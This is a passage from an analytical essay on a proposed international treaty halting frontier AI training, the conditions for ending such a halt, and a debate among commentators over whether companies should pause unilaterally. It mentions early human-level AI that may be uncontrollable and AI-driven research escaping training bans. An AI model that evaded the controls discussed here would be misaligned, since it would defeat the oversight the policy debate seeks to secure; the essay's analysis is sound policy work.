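But the November 2025 draft also warns against waiting, because chips spread, secret facilities become more likely, and models improve. It says the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, partly because the models that existed then weren't obviously capable of speeding up AI research much. Once a model can do that, banning new training isn't enough, because people could use the model to find more efficient methods. Governments would also have to control what existing models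 do, which the draft says would probably be more invasive and perhaps impossible. A year later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, though partly on the basis of models it had yet to build. A treaty signed now would probably need strict rules on using models as well as on training them, and the draft says little about rules on use.

### How the halt would end

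The treaty is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The authors say the details are open to debate and suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in their field
- there is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
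- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or international stability. In the version presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues also cite a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely.

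The proposed treaty does not say how these conditions would be measured or who would decide whether they had been met. Under the council's voting rules, the United States and China would both have to agree before the limits could rise, so either could keep the halt in place. A government that wanted to resume development could argue that the scientists had reached a consensus, while one that was behind could deny it for as long as the halt helped it. A frustrated government might then leave the treaty.

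There are good reasons not to write the conditions in detail now. Anthropic found that it couldn't specify safeguards for models it didn't yet understand, and nobody knows what a proof of alignment would look like. The gap is also less dangerous in the treaty, because work would stay stopped until someone wrote the conditions. Under Anthropic's first policy and the construction permit at Shoreham, work continued while the requirements were missing.

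California's ban on new nuclear reactors shows the drawback of a halt that lasts until a problem is solved, since the state has no power to create the waste disposal method that would end the ban. The treaty's members could pay for alignment research, but the articles on training, chips and research don't assign that work to anyone or set a timetable for it. The research the draft assigns to its technical body is on better ways to monitor chips.

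The training limits would also restrict alignment researchers mostly to models no more capable than those that existed when the halt began, so even methods with a long record of success might not work on superintelligence. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, which might let researchers move to more capable models in small steps, but the authors don't describe such a sequence. They also distrust Plan A's approach of having AIs do much of the research, because early human-level systems might be neither aligned nor controllable, and might not be able to solve the problem quickly.

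| Part of a plan | What the treaty fills in | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| End state | A world that uses existing AI and doesn't train anything much more capable | What comes after the halt, including who would control superintelligence |
| Route | Stages from sharing information to a full halt | The steps from the halt to safe superintelligence |
| Actors and resources | Two lead governments, a technical body, inspectors and a budget | Who does the alignment research and who pays for it |
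| Intermediate checks | Chip registers updated every 90 days, inspections, approval of mid-sized runs | How to measure progress on alignment |
| If a step fails | Sanctions and disruption if someone cheats | What to do if alignment stays unsolved or the treaty starts to collapse |

The middle column is detailed enough for diplomats to start negotiating. The gaps all concern what happens after the halt, which the authors regard as temporary. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so governments should prepare for a much longer halt.

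The treaty could fail before then. If its risk of failure were about 50% per decade, as Plan A estimates for its own slowdown, it would have about a one in eight chance of lasting thirty years (0.5³). The comparison is rough. If a halt held back both chips and methods, its early end would leave the world in less danger than the collapse of a deal that had let computing power grow. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They don't say how leaders should choose.

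### The quarrel over stopping alone

People who want such a treaty disagree about what companies should do until governments agree to one. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, started an argument with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, he means the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

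Alexander supports trying to get a global pause but expects the attempt to fail. He thinks many of the futures that go well will come from the fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies use their lead for safety work. Plan C depends on those companies having a lead and employees who care about alignment. If the companies stop and the employees leave, the least worried developers will be in front. In his view, the campaign makes Plan C less likely to work and may not even make a pause more likely.

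Mowshowitz agrees that a pause may not happen and that the fallback matters, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that the full version of SURA would harm the fallback, but says that hardly anyone holds that version and that Alexander is wrong to see a consensus behind it. He argues that people can urge companies to stop and also prepare for the case where they don't, and that moderate pressure would probably help the fallback too. He considers it wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and rejects the defence that somebody else would build it anyway.

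In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) makes a similar complaint and proposes an alternative. A company would stop its frontier training runs, define the pause in its own terms, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals didn't follow, it would resume. This gives the pause a condition for ending and limits how much of its lead the company can lose, which answers much of Alexander's objection. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get a company to promise to pause if its rivals do, as Anthropic's policy does in some cases, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies rarely do.

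The treaty proposal shares Alexander's view that a country pausing alone would gain only a few months, but it disagrees with his fallback.

### How likely an agreement is, and how hard alignment is

The dispute depends on two estimates, as an invented example shows. Suppose a global agreement has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 95% of the time. Suppose also that a campaign for companies to stop would make the agreement more likely but cut the fallback's chance of success by a tenth.

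| | Optimist about alignment | Pessimist about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback succeeds without the campaign | 75% | 10% |
| Fallback succeeds with the campaign | 67.5% | 9% |
| Overall chance of a good outcome without the campaign | 77% | 18.5% |
| Chance of agreement needed for the campaign to break even | About 35% | About 11% |

An optimist should oppose the campaign unless it more than triples the chance of an agreement, while a pessimist should support it if it raises that chance by a single percentage point. If Mowshowitz is right that moderate pressure doesn't harm the fallback, any increase in the chance of an agreement would be a gain, so both should support the campaign.

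The optimist's figure is close to Alexander's. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, but thinks a really good version of the fallback would work at least 90% of the time. He reasoned that a world with such a version would be much better than the one he expects, so the risk should be a little less than half as high. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

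Mowshowitz is unsure how hard alignment is, but can easily see how the risk might exceed 90%. The companies might carry out a sound method badly, or their method might not work at all. In *The Curve Bends You*, he describes the companies' approach as aligning today's AI well enough to have it work out the rest, and says the middle step is missing. He thinks alignment is one of the hardest things to get right this way, even for an AI that means well, because each generation would amplify the mistakes of the one before. Alexander expects the early fixes to hold until the AIs can take over the work. No experiment has tested either view on systems more capable than their overseers.

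There is slightly more evidence about the politics. In October Mowshowitz reported that the attack on Hugging Face, the researcher Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, and surrounding events had alarmed AI company employees and were quickly raising concern among officials in Washington. That supports his claim that resignations raise awareness, but the attack happened in the same few months and may have caused most of the alarm. Concern in Washington also falls far short of an agreement with China.

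Alexander's fallback also has gaps. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, quotes Alexander's description of it, in which careful companies release their AI "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals overtake them. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, claims only medium confidence in his reply. He thinks the fallback amounts in practice to openly racing for dominance, because in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and speeds up. Alexander could answer that using a lead to improve safety is different from using it to gain power, but outsiders would have to trust the company to use it for safety.

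Even a company that solved alignment would have to decide what to do with the result. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that he doesn't want to hand the future over to AI, but that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse in some way. Without a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, he thinks, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. This is a reason to halt even before anyone has an end state in mind, and it puts the burden of describing one on the people who want to build superintelligence. Governments could spend decades on the question under the treaty, whereas under the fallback a company with a lead of 6 to 12 months would have to settle it in whatever time was left after the safety work.
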